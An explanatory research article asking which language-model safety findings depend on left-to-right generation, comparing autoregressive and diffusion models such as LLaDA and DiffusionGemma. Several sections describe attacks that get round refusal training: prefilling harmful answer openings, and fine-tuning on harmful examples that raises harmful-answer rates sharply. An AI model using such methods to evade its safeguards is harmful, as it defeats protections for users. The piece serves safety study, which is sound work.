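# Which Safety Findings from Transformers Are Artifacts of Autoregression

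## Left-to-right generation and the alternatives to it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and generates new text by sampling from them. Almost every model behind a well-known chatbot is autoregressive, meaning it writes its answer from left to right, one small unit at a time, and never changes a unit after writing it. Most of what researchers know about language model safety comes from autoregressive models, including how a model comes to refuse a dangerous request, how an attacker gets around the refusal, and what a monitor can detect in a half-finished answer. Some of these findings may be side effects of writing from left to right and may not hold for language models in general. Researchers can now check this by studying diffusion language models, which fill in an answer in other orders.

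Text is divided into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Developers first train a network to predict tokens in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues any text in a plausible way, including harmful text such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations so that it answers questions, and often follow this with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training is the part of these later stages that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. An answer that declines a request is called a refusal, and many refusals open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that".

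### What the word "transformer" runs together

People often call chatbot models transformers, which lumps together four separate design choices: the network, the training objective, the causal mask and the sampler. A safety finding could depend on any of them.

A transformer is a stack of layers built around attention. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions, using weights that the network computes anew for each text. At the top, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This design does not require the network to generate text in any particular order.

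The order comes from the training objective. In the notation of Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, slightly simplified, an autoregressive model defines the probability of a text x of L tokens as

p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to L.

A left-to-right language model computes the probability of a text as the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. This formula is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact in any order, including right to left or an order that jumps around. Left to right is therefore a choice, though a natural one for language. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) points out that the lowest loss training can reach is also the same for every order, because it is the entropy of the data.

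The causal mask makes left-to-right models efficient to train. During training, the network reads a whole passage at once and predicts every token in parallel, each from the true tokens before it. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, counts this parallel training as part of what made the approach so scalable. The mask blocks attention from each position to all later ones, so the network cannot look ahead and copy the token it has to predict. Later text therefore cannot change what the network has computed at an earlier token, so software stores those results and reuses them.

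The sampler is the rule that turns probabilities into text. In autoregressive generation, it picks a next token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. It never goes back to change earlier tokens. A model can write "wait, that is wrong", but the wrong words remain in the text and influence everything after them.

Designers can vary these choices separately. Mamba, a recurrent network from 2023, has no attention and passes a fixed-size summary of the text forward from token to token. It still trains on the left-to-right formula and commits to one token at a time, so it is autoregressive without being a transformer. Most diffusion language models are transformers without being autoregressive. LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained from scratch, is an ordinary transformer without the causal mask, and it does not write from left to right. The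 model in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* is an intermediate case, a GPT-style network that learns to predict tokens in random orders.

### How a masked diffusion model learns and writes

Diffusion came to text from image generation. Developers define a process that gradually destroys information, then train a network to reverse it. For images, the process adds random noise to the pixels. Text is harder because a token can't be slightly blurred. One family of methods adds noise to the numerical vectors that represent tokens. According to Dieleman, research on this approach nearly stopped after 2023, perhaps partly because one such model had needed 64 times the training effort of an autoregressive one, and revived only recently. The method that became dominant works on the tokens directly, most simply by blanking them out. A blank position is called "masked", a term unrelated to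 the causal mask.

LLaDA is the standard example. For each training text, the procedure draws a number t at random between 0 and 1 and blanks out every token independently with probability t. The network sees whatever remains, to the left and to the right of each gap, and gives probabilities for all the blanks at once. Training minimises

Loss = −E[ (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | xₜ) ],

where xₜ is the partly blanked text, the sum runs over its blank positions, and E is the average over texts, values of t and random choices of blanks. The factor 1/t evens out the contributions. At t = 0.1 only about one token in ten is blank, and each of them counts ten times.

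Older networks such as BERT also learned by filling in blanks, but the share of text blanked out was fixed. In LLaDA the share varies up to 1, so the network learns to write from nothing as well as to fill gaps. Nie and colleagues stress that this makes the loss an upper bound on the text's negative log-likelihood, which autoregressive training minimises directly. When they fine-tune the model on conversations, they leave the user's prompt intact and blank out only the answer.

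LLaDA starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, with a length set in advance. In each denoising step, the network predicts every blank, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and turns the rest back into blanks, which is called remasking. If a step moves from noise level t to a lower level s, the sampler remasks a fraction s/t of the new predictions. For an answer of 100 tokens generated in four equal steps, the first step remasks three quarters of the predictions and keeps 25. The second remasks two thirds of the remaining 75 and keeps another 25, and so on until no blanks are left. If the answer is shorter than the set length, the model fills the remaining positions with end-of-text tokens, which the software removes.

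Choosing at random which predictions to keep would match the training process. Nie and colleagues also use low-confidence remasking, which keeps the predictions with the highest probability. Despite the name, LLaDA remasks only predictions made in the current step, and once it keeps a token, that token is final, as in an autoregressive model.

### One sentence, written both ways

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the model answers "I cannot help with that", where each word is one token. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

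An autoregressive model needs five passes to generate "I cannot help with that", one per word. It assigns each word a probability given all the words before it: 0.9 for "I", 0.8 for "cannot", 0.9 for "help", 0.95 for "with" and 0.9 for "that". The probability of the whole sentence is the product, about 0.55. The second pass determines whether the sentence is a refusal. If the sampler had drawn "can" instead of "cannot", the sentence would probably have become an offer of help.

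A masked diffusion model might write the same sentence in three denoising steps, with the most confident guesses kept each time:

| Step | Answer before the step | Best guess for each blank | Tokens committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ | I 0.70, cannot 0.45, help 0.60, with 0.80, that 0.75 | with, that |
| 2 | □ □ □ with that | I 0.85, cannot 0.55, help 0.95 | I, help |
| 3 | I □ help with that | cannot 0.80 | cannot |

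In this example, the word that makes the sentence a refusal is generated last. In an autoregressive model, the tokens that open an answer are always the ones the model commits to first, so experiments on such a model cannot show whether it matters that they come first in the text or that they were generated first. In a diffusion model, the opening tokens and the first ones generated can be different.

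In step 1 of the table, the sampler commits "with" and "that" in a single pass, drawing each independently of the other. This is harmless here, but it can produce incoherent text. Suppose a model gives equal probability to "cannot help" and "am happy" for the second and third positions, and none to any other pair. If the sampler draws the two words independently, half of all draws produce "cannot happy" or "am help". *DUEL* (2026) includes this independence in its formal description of the sampler. Taking more steps reduces the problem, and committing one token per step removes it, but both make generation slower.

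### Why random blanks amount to random orders

The table looks quite unlike left-to-right writing, yet the two training objectives are close relatives. Let σ be a random ordering of the L positions. A model trained to predict tokens one by one in random orders minimises, in the form that *dUltra* (2025) gives,

Loss = −E[ Σ log p(x_σ(k) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(k−1)) ], for k = 1 to L,

with the average taken over all orderings. This equals the masked diffusion loss, and a count shows why. Consider one particular prediction: m positions are blank, the other L − m are visible, and the network has to predict one of the blanks.

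In masked diffusion, the weight of this prediction is the chance of that exact pattern of blanks, times 1/t, averaged over t:

∫ (1/t) · tᵐ (1 − t)ᴸ⁻ᵐ dt = (m − 1)! (L − m)! / L!, with t running from 0 to 1.

Under random orderings, the same prediction comes up whenever the L − m visible tokens come first, in any of (L − m)! orders, followed by the token in question and then the other m − 1 blanks, in any of (m − 1)! orders. Dividing by the L! possible orderings gives (L − m)! · (m − 1)! / L!, the same fraction as before. In the example, predicting "help" when only "with" and "that" are visible has a weight of 2! · 2! / 5!, or 1/30, under both calculations. The match requires that the network's predictions depend on the visible tokens alone and not separately on t. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) makes this condition explicit, and LLaDA meets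 it.

A masked diffusion model is therefore an autoregressive model over shuffled orders, and left to right is one of the 120 orders in which it could learn the five-word sentence. It still generates step by step, with each new token depending on the tokens already committed. Any safety finding caused by that dependence could reappear in a diffusion model, but it would follow the order in which tokens are committed instead of the order in which they are read. The difference from a left-to-right model is the choice of order. Training weights all orders equally, whereas a sampler that keeps the most confident guesses heavily favours some of them. *DUEL* uses the term "unmasking policy" for the rule that chooses which positions to fill next, based on the tokens so far.

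Masked diffusion models still differ internally from any-order autoregressive models, which normally keep causal attention and so have information about the order in which tokens were generated, as *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. Masked diffusion models attend in all directions and have no such information. Given "I □ help with that", nothing in LLaDA's input shows whether "that" was filled in first or last. LLaDA also recomputes its internal state at every position in every step, so what a researcher reads from the activations at a given word may change as the model fills in the rest of the answer.

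Learning to predict tokens in every order is harder than learning only left to right. For a five-token sentence, a left-to-right model has five prediction problems to learn, one for each prefix, while a masked diffusion model has one for every possible pattern of blanks. There are 31 such patterns for five tokens and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, and *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) shows that minimizing the diffusion model's loss requires solving all of them. When *Any-Order GPT* compared the two objectives on the same network, the any-order version learned markedly more slowly at first. Shuffling tokens in blocks gave a speed between those of left-to-right and fully random order. *Seed Diffusion* (2025) attributes the lag of diffusion models at that time to the many orders that are redundant or fit language badly. Its remedy was to train the model further on a selection of good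 orders that the model itself had produced.

### Blocks, and tokens that can still change

Denoising a whole answer at once is awkward because the length has to be set beforehand and, without a causal mask, the software cannot reuse earlier computations. Generating the answer in blocks eases both problems. After fine-tuning, LLaDA can denoise its answer one block at a time, from left to right.

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma, an open model, by converting its autoregressive Gemma 4. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model denoises a block of 256 tokens at a time, with attention in both directions inside the block. It then freezes the block and processes it with causal attention while generating the next one. The model therefore generates blocks from left to right but isn't bound to that order within a block, which can easily hold a refusal of a sentence or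 two.

Within the block, DiffusionGemma also differs from masked diffusion. It starts from random tokens instead of blanks. In every step, the network proposes a token for each of the 256 positions. The sampler accepts proposals in order of increasing entropy, a measure of how widely the network spreads its probability across tokens, until their combined entropy reaches a set limit. It puts new random tokens in the other positions, and later steps may replace accepted tokens. The process ends when the average entropy is very low and two successive steps agree on every token, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average.

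In one example from the report, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma must give the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before showing their reasoning. Gemma 4 opens with −1, works through the arithmetic, arrives at −25 and has to append a correction. DiffusionGemma also favours −1 in its first step, but as the reasoning develops later in the block, the answer changes to −15 and then to −25, and the finished text contains no mistake. This is a single chosen example, with both models' extended reasoning mode switched off. It shows that the early guess and the final opening of an answer can differ, which is impossible in an autoregressive model.

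### Diffusion models in late 2026

Speed is the main reason for the commercial interest. When an autoregressive model serves one user, the hardware spends most of its time moving the model's weights out of memory, once for every token. A DiffusionGemma step takes 3.2 times as long on the processor as a single-token step of Gemma 4, but yields about 20 tokens on average. On one Nvidia H100 chip, DiffusionGemma writes about 1,480 tokens per second, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 using its fastest decoding method. The advantage in total output fades once roughly 32 users share the chip.

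The most capable diffusion model is Mercury 3, which Inception released on October 19, 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and writes 1,068 tokens per second. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it scores higher on Inception's own benchmarks than three small, fast models: Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, GLM-5.3 Flash from Zhipu and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Inception says it is also four to eight times as fast as these models. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) puts it level with the low and middle tiers of OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves it behind their flagships. Mercury 3 does occasionally beat a larger model. One of Inception's customers found that it completed half of 50 web-navigation tasks, more than GPT-6.1 Sol did.

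DiffusionGemma allows a closer measurement, because its autoregressive parent is public and because the converted weights can still run from left to right. The scores below, in percent, are with extended reasoning switched on:

| Benchmark | Gemma 4, left to right | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | Mercury 2, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 91.7 |
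| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 96.5 |

On the competition problems, the diffusion version scores 19 points below its parent, and switching the same weights to left-to-right generation recovers 15 of those points. Longer answers in left-to-right mode may account for part of that recovery. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* attributes the overall gap to a short conversion, training that favoured speed, and the lack of diffusion pretraining. Mercury 2, an earlier Inception model of unknown size, beats Gemma 4 on two of the four tests, so a gap this large is not inherent to diffusion.

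Inception offers Mercury only as a service, so outside safety researchers can test its answers but cannot inspect its activations or swap its sampler. Experiments that require either have to use open models such as LLaDA and DiffusionGemma.

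## How to tell an artifact from a general result

A left-to-right model commits tokens in the order they appear in the text, so a token's position always matches the step at which the model commits it. A diffusion model can separate the two, as the five-word refusal showed. On a grid of positions against denoising steps, experiments on autoregressive models cover only the diagonal, while experiments on diffusion models can also measure the other squares.

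### Four verdicts

A finding is position-bound if it belongs to particular places in a left-to-right text, such as the first words of an answer. A diffusion model whose sampler fills in the opening last could provide evidence of this. If the opening words still decide whether the model refuses, and words committed earlier in the middle of the answer do not, then the effect depends on the words' position rather than on when they were committed. Techniques that need a finished beginning are also position-bound. An example would be a monitor that reads a growing answer from the left and fails on a model that finishes the middle first.

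A finding is order-bound if it concerns the tokens that a step-by-step generator commits to first, wherever they appear in the text. The effect should move if the sampler generates tokens in a different order. In a model that writes from right to left, the closing words would have the influence that the opening words have in an ordinary chatbot. Order-bound findings carry over to diffusion models, but a defence built around the first words of an answer would protect the wrong words if the model commits to others first.

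A finding is order-independent if it appears at about the same strength whether the model writes left to right, right to left, in random order or starting with its most confident guesses. To show this, researchers need to test orders that really differ and include at least one model that was never trained left to right. A finding that fits none of the other verdicts is untested, even if researchers have checked it in ways that cannot distinguish between those verdicts.

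Real results can also be mixed. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) placed ready-made phrases at different points in a blank answer and found that early commitment and an early position in the answer both mattered.

### Experiments ranked by what they hold fixed

We can attribute a difference to the order in which a model writes tokens only if nothing else changed. The table ranks seven comparisons by this standard, from least to most controlled. Dream-7B, in the third row, is a diffusion model whose developers started from the weights of Alibaba's autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B.

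| Comparison | Held fixed | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated models | The test questions | Almost everything |
| LLaDA-8B and Llama-3-8B | Size, type of network, rough ability | Data, weights, safety training, order |
| Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Size, layers, starting weights | Further training, attention, safety training, order |
| A left-to-right model with and without backtracking | Network, starting weights, direction | Whether written text is final, extra training |
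| Left-to-right and right-to-left twins | Network, data, training method | Direction |
| A left-to-right model with two sets of safety data | Network, starting weights, generation | Training examples |
| One diffusion model with several samplers | All weights and all training | Order, and with it the quality of the text |

Comparing unrelated models is nearly useless for identifying artifacts of autoregression, because safety varies so much among autoregressive models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested thirteen model families, with models ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters. Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5-Air, both from mid-2025, were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, which is much smaller and more than a year older. A similar gap between a diffusion model and an unrelated autoregressive model could therefore have causes other than diffusion.

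*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compares matched pairs of models, which have similar sizes and architectures but generate text differently. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B and the autoregressive model Llama-3-8B have similar designs and comparable scores on general benchmarks, but different developers trained them on different data. The diffusion model Dream-7B started from the weights of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B, so the two share most of their knowledge. Guo and Tan concede that even the lightest conversion to diffusion changes the weights and may shift what the model knows. They compared mainly base models because instruction-tuned diffusion models vary so much in how often they refuse, with Dream refusing too much. Base models suit a study of factual errors, which the diffusion models made more often. Findings about refusals need to be tested on the tuned versions, which are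 less closely matched.

Two papers offer more closely matched pairs. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) trained both kinds of model and changed only the attention, the blanking of the input and the tokens to predict. In *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026), a converted model has the same layers and width as its autoregressive parent and differs in architecture only in its attention mask. The first paper is about learning from scarce data and the second is about converting models with little training, but a safety researcher could use either method and give both models in the pair identical safety training.

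Right-to-left models differ less from standard left-to-right models than diffusion models do, since they keep the causal mask and commit to one token at a time. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the next-token objective has no built-in direction. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that forward and reversed models reach similar losses when both train from scratch, including in German, Korean and Arabic. The forward model does better when training continues from an existing model, so a fair comparison needs both models trained from scratch. The reversed model generates the last words of the answer first, so comparing the two separates the effect of a token's position in the text from the effect of when it was generated. The cleanest test would leave the user's prompt in its normal order and reverse only the answer. *LEDOM* (2025)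 describes a large right-to-left model, but notes that nobody has thoroughly investigated the safety of such models and warns that they may bypass protections designed for left-to-right text.

Running the same weights with several samplers removes every difference in training. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026), a good template, compares four rules for committing tokens. Two commit only at the frontier, where the finished text on the left meets the blanks, and two commit confident guesses anywhere in a window. Within each pair, one rule commits a single token per step and the other commits several. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the frontier rules scored 3 to 46 points higher on every model, while committing several tokens at once changed accuracy by at most two points. This comparison separates order from parallelism, as a safety experiment also needs to do. The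 results also show a weakness of varying only the sampler, because the order of writing affects the quality of the text. One possible remedy is to train the model for the unusual order. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* shows that training can optimise a decoding order if different positions follow different noise schedules.

Some left-to-right models can take text back, so they can be used to test whether a finding depends on tokens being final. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to emit a reset token after an unsafe passage and restart its answer, at most once. The user never sees the discarded passage, but it stays in the context during the second attempt, so the output is revisable but still depends on earlier tokens. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation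 and go back by a set number of tokens. It also reports that a model tuned on data from an earlier backtracking method did significantly worse on a general chat benchmark than an ordinary tuned model. Any change in that model's safety could therefore come from weaker answers.

Diffusion models that edit tokens go further, because the old token disappears from the text. DiffusionGemma is one example, although its predictions from the previous step still feed into the next. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded 600 of its answers and counted 4,524 times that an accepted position reopened. The median was two per answer, and 220 answers had none. LLaDA2.1, a successor of LLaDA, can also edit committed tokens. A finding that depends on early mistakes being permanent should weaken in both models.

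Changing only the training data tests whether a finding depends on that data and not just on left-to-right generation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that safety training takes a shortcut by shifting the first few tokens toward a refusal and relying on the model's tendency to continue as it began. If researchers trained the same model on refusals that start halfway through an answer, and the first few tokens lost their special influence on the rest, then left-to-right generation would not be sufficient to produce that influence. It might still be necessary, and only testing a model that writes in another order can settle that.

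### Recurrent and hybrid networks

If a finding holds in Mamba or another recurrent network, it does not depend on the transformer. It may still depend on autoregression, since these networks also generate text from left to right. The same goes for hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with attention.

Researchers can now vary both the network and the way it generates text. In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) converted Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, in which three of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention, into diffusion models. They made the attention layers bidirectional and left the recurrent layers running from left to right. As a control, they also converted Qwen3-1.7B, which uses only attention and is close in size to the hybrid Qwen3.5-2B (1.41 billion core parameters against 1.37 billion). These two converted models and their autoregressive originals cover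 all four combinations of network (hybrid or attention-only) and generation method (autoregressive or diffusion).

If a safety finding appeared in both parent models but in neither converted model, that would suggest autoregression is the cause. If it appeared in the attention-only models but not in the hybrids, the network architecture would be the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because the two parents also differ in training and tokenizer. Xue and colleagues studied the diffusion models before any instruction tuning, so researchers would first have to give all four models the same safety training.

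### DiffusionGemma as an opportunity

According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, DiffusionGemma was converted from the finished, public version of Gemma 4 using fewer than 10% of the tokens used to train Gemma 4. Since DiffusionGemma can still generate text from left to right with causal attention, a researcher can put the same harmful requests to Gemma 4, to DiffusionGemma in left-to-right mode, and to DiffusionGemma in diffusion mode. Any difference between the two left-to-right runs comes from the extra training, and any difference between DiffusionGemma's two modes comes from how it generates text, because the weights are identical.

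Switching modes changes both the attention mask and the generation order. A fourth run could separate their effects by using bidirectional attention with a sampler that accepts proposed tokens only from left to right. This is possible because the model's recommended sampler is optional.

Length is harder to control. Across seven benchmarks with extended reasoning, Gemma 4 averaged 7,207 tokens per answer, while DiffusionGemma averaged 5,184 when generating from left to right and 4,001 in diffusion mode. A judge that checks for detailed instructions could rate the shorter answers as less harmful.

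In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) compared the pair on one safety question and found that a monitor could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's written output as from Gemma 4's. They add that this result depends heavily on DiffusionGemma's particular design and training, so it doesn't establish the same for diffusion models in general.

### Confounds

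The best-studied diffusion models have very different origins. LLaDA-8B trained on 2.3 trillion tokens from scratch, whereas most others began as autoregressive models:

| Diffusion model | Starting point | Diffusion training | GSM8K before conversion | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Random weights | 2.3 trillion tokens | none | 71.3 |
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 580 billion | 79.6 | 74.9 |
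| dQwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | 50 billion | 87.3 | 75.0 |
| dQwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50 billion | 35.0 | 8.5 |
| DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B | Under 10% of parent's tokens | 96.7 | 96.3 |

The first four rows come from Xue and colleagues, who ran all the diffusion models with the same sampler. Google DeepMind's scores for DiffusionGemma used extended reasoning and are not comparable with the others.

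A diffusion model converted from an autoregressive model can keep some of the original model's properties. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much each layer changes the network's internal representation of the text. In LLaDA, the first 13 layers change it very little. Dream, which was converted from Qwen2.5, has no such plateau, and its layer-by-layer pattern closely matches Qwen2.5's. Properties related to safety can carry over too. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) found a 30.9% overlap between the neurons linked to refusal in Dream and in Qwen2.5, and none with unrelated models.

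A finding's persistence in Dream or DiffusionGemma is weak evidence that it is general. A finding that holds for any language model should survive conversion, but one produced by left-to-right training may survive too, because the conversion was unlikely to remove it. Persistence in LLaDA, which was not converted, counts for more. A finding's disappearance from a converted model is also informative, provided the text is equally good, because inheritance made the finding more likely to persist.

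LLaDA inherits no weights from a left-to-right model, but it probably learned to refuse from answers that such models wrote or that imitate theirs. Wang and colleagues found that 97% of its safe answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, follow the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which left-to-right chatbots made familiar. If nearly every refusal in the training data opens with an apology, the opening may determine whether a model refuses, even if the model has no preferred direction. Refusals that open in other ways, or that come late in the answer, would help to separate the effect of the training data from the effect of generation order.

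A sampler may also write nearly from left to right even when it isn't set to do so. Xue and colleagues measure this by taking all pairs of positions that the model fills in different steps and calculating the fraction in which the left one is filled first. Strict left-to-right writing scores 1 and random order scores 0.5. On programming problems, four diffusion models, including LLaDA and Dream, scored between 0.88 and 0.97. The invented refusal "I cannot help with that", which began with "with that" and ended with "cannot", would score only 0.125, because one of its eight such pairs is in order.

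The four models scored only about 0.64 among neighbouring positions. That figure may matter more for refusals, because their decisive words are close together. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) uses almost the same name for a different measure, the share of steps that fill the leftmost remaining blank, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

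The order in which a model commits tokens also depends on the task and the sampler. Guo and Tan describe LLaDA as nearly autoregressive and Dream as truly non-sequential, but they gave the two models different samplers, while Xue and colleagues used one for both. For DiffusionGemma, Asaria and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a token's position and when it was committed, where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. It was 0.43 to 0.60 for mathematics, code, facts and open-ended instructions, and about zero for JSON, a rigid data format. None of the six kinds of prompt they tested was a harmful request, so a safety experiment has to record the order on refusals. It should also leave out end-of-text tokens, because DiffusionGemma commits them early and this would distort the result.

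Safety training is less mature for diffusion models than for autoregressive models, and its effects are uneven. With its standard sampler, LLaDA gave unsafe answers to about 1% of the requests in StrongREJECT and to 29% of those in HarmBench. Dream's rates were 2% and 10%. A weakness on HarmBench might come from limited training data rather than diffusion. Comparing each tuned model with its own base model helps because it isolates the effect of safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) made that comparison for autoregressive models.

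Most of this evidence also comes from small models. LLaDA and Dream have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and DiffusionGemma uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. Size can reverse a result. When Xue and colleagues doubled the conversion training from 50 to 100 billion tokens, their smallest model improved on five of seven benchmarks, while their largest got worse on six.

The judges also introduce bias. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* used GPT-4 to rate the answers to 330 harmful instructions, while Wang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a smaller model built for the purpose, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable. To trace refusals during denoising, Wang and colleagues looked for tokens such as "sorry" and "can't". This works for a model that refuses with one stock phrase but would miss refusals worded differently.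 Human readers should check a sample of answers from every model and sampler in the comparison.

Garbled text causes the opposite error. If a model writes a broken recipe for a poison, a judge may well call the answer safe although the model never refused. Changing the order in which a model writes can lower its score on school mathematics by up to 46 points, so a safety finding may vanish under a new order because the model can no longer write a competent harmful answer. Dream is a fairer test than dQwen3.5-0.8B because it scores only five points below its parent on GSM8K, while dQwen3.5-0.8B lost three quarters of its parent's score. Experimenters can count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately, and measure each sampler on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

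### A difference in differences

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a prefill works better against left-to-right generation than against other kinds. A prefill is text placed in the model's answer before the model begins to generate, and in this example it is a short phrase of agreement. The researcher measures the harmful-answer rate, which is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer. All numbers in this example are invented and are percentages or percentage points.

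| Run | Harmful-answer rate without prefill | With prefill | Effect of prefill | Usable answers to harmless requests | Effect ÷ usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, left to right | 4 | 67 | 63 | 90 | 70 |
| Converted model, left to right | 6 | 62 | 56 | 80 | 70 |
| Converted model, diffusion | 12 | 51 | 39 | 60 | 65 |

With the prefill in place, the parent gives harmful answers 16 points more often than the diffusion run. That comparison ignores the different starting rates. A difference in differences first subtracts each run's own rate without the prefill:

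(51 − 12) − (67 − 4) = 39 − 63 = −24 points.

The prefill is 24 points less effective against the diffusion run. The middle row separates the two causes of this gap. Conversion training accounts for 7 points (the drop from 63 to 56), and the switch from left-to-right generation to diffusion accounts for the other 17.

Most of diffusion's apparent protection against prefills came from poor text quality. If the judge counts garbled answers as safe, a prefill can produce a harmful answer only when the model writes a usable one. Dividing each effect by the share of usable answers estimates how often the prefill overcame a refusal. The results are 70, 70 and 65 points, which shrinks the gap from 24 points to 5.

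The calculation assumes that the model writes as competently about harmful subjects as about harmless ones. It also assumes that, if the order made no difference, the prefill would raise both rates by the same number of percentage points. This second assumption is doubtful when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent.

Sample size also matters. With 330 requests and independent rates, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points on the 24-point raw gap and about 12 points on the 5-point corrected gap. Distinguishing the corrected gap from zero would take roughly 2,000 requests.

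## Refusals decided in the first few tokens

The best-known finding about how language models refuse is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which studied the autoregressive models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Both models write from left to right, so the tokens at the start of an answer are also the ones generated first, and the finding could depend on either their position in the answer or the order in which they are generated.

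### The 2024 measurements

Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, one token at a time. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. Both models then read the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and each gave its probabilities for token k. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

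D(k) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D(k) is zero when the two models agree.

Suppose only two tokens can open the answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins harmful instructions. In this invented example, the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 2.16. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model might give 0.05 to switching to a refusal and 0.95 to continuing, while the base model gives 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence there is about 0.016, more than a hundred times smaller.

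The real curves had this shape in both model families, with high divergence at the first few tokens and low divergence afterwards. Safety training had changed how the models open an answer, but once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models continued it much as the base models would. The curves cannot show whether the drop in divergence comes from position or context, because a later token also has more harmful text before it.

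In a second experiment, the base models continued answers that began with the first words of a refusal. Without this opening, base Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully and base Gemma-7B answered 85.4% harmfully. After "I apologize" the rates fell to 14.4% and 14.1%, and after "I apologize, but I cannot" they fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, close to the rates of the chat models. People who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do the thing anyway, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training therefore only has to supply the opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

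Starting the response with a harmful answer instead of a refusal often bypassed the safety training. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens in place, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues largely removed this weakness by changing the training data. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and half of the time the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The model then diverged more from the base model at later tokens than before, and the success rate of harmful openings fell to 2.8% for five tokens and 4.5% for 40. The retrained model still wrote from left to right, so left-to-right generation alone does not confine safety to the first few tokens.

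Limiting changes to the first few tokens during fine-tuning also preserved most refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmful-answer rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose only to 4.6% when the training objective strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and weakly discouraged changes to later ones.

### A refusal is predictable before the first word

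Later work confirms that the opening of a response reveals whether the model is refusing, but finds that the model's activations reveal this even earlier. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse if it always picked the most probable next token. The classifier used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one request that the model refused and one that it did not, the classifier scored the refused one higher more than 99% of the time.

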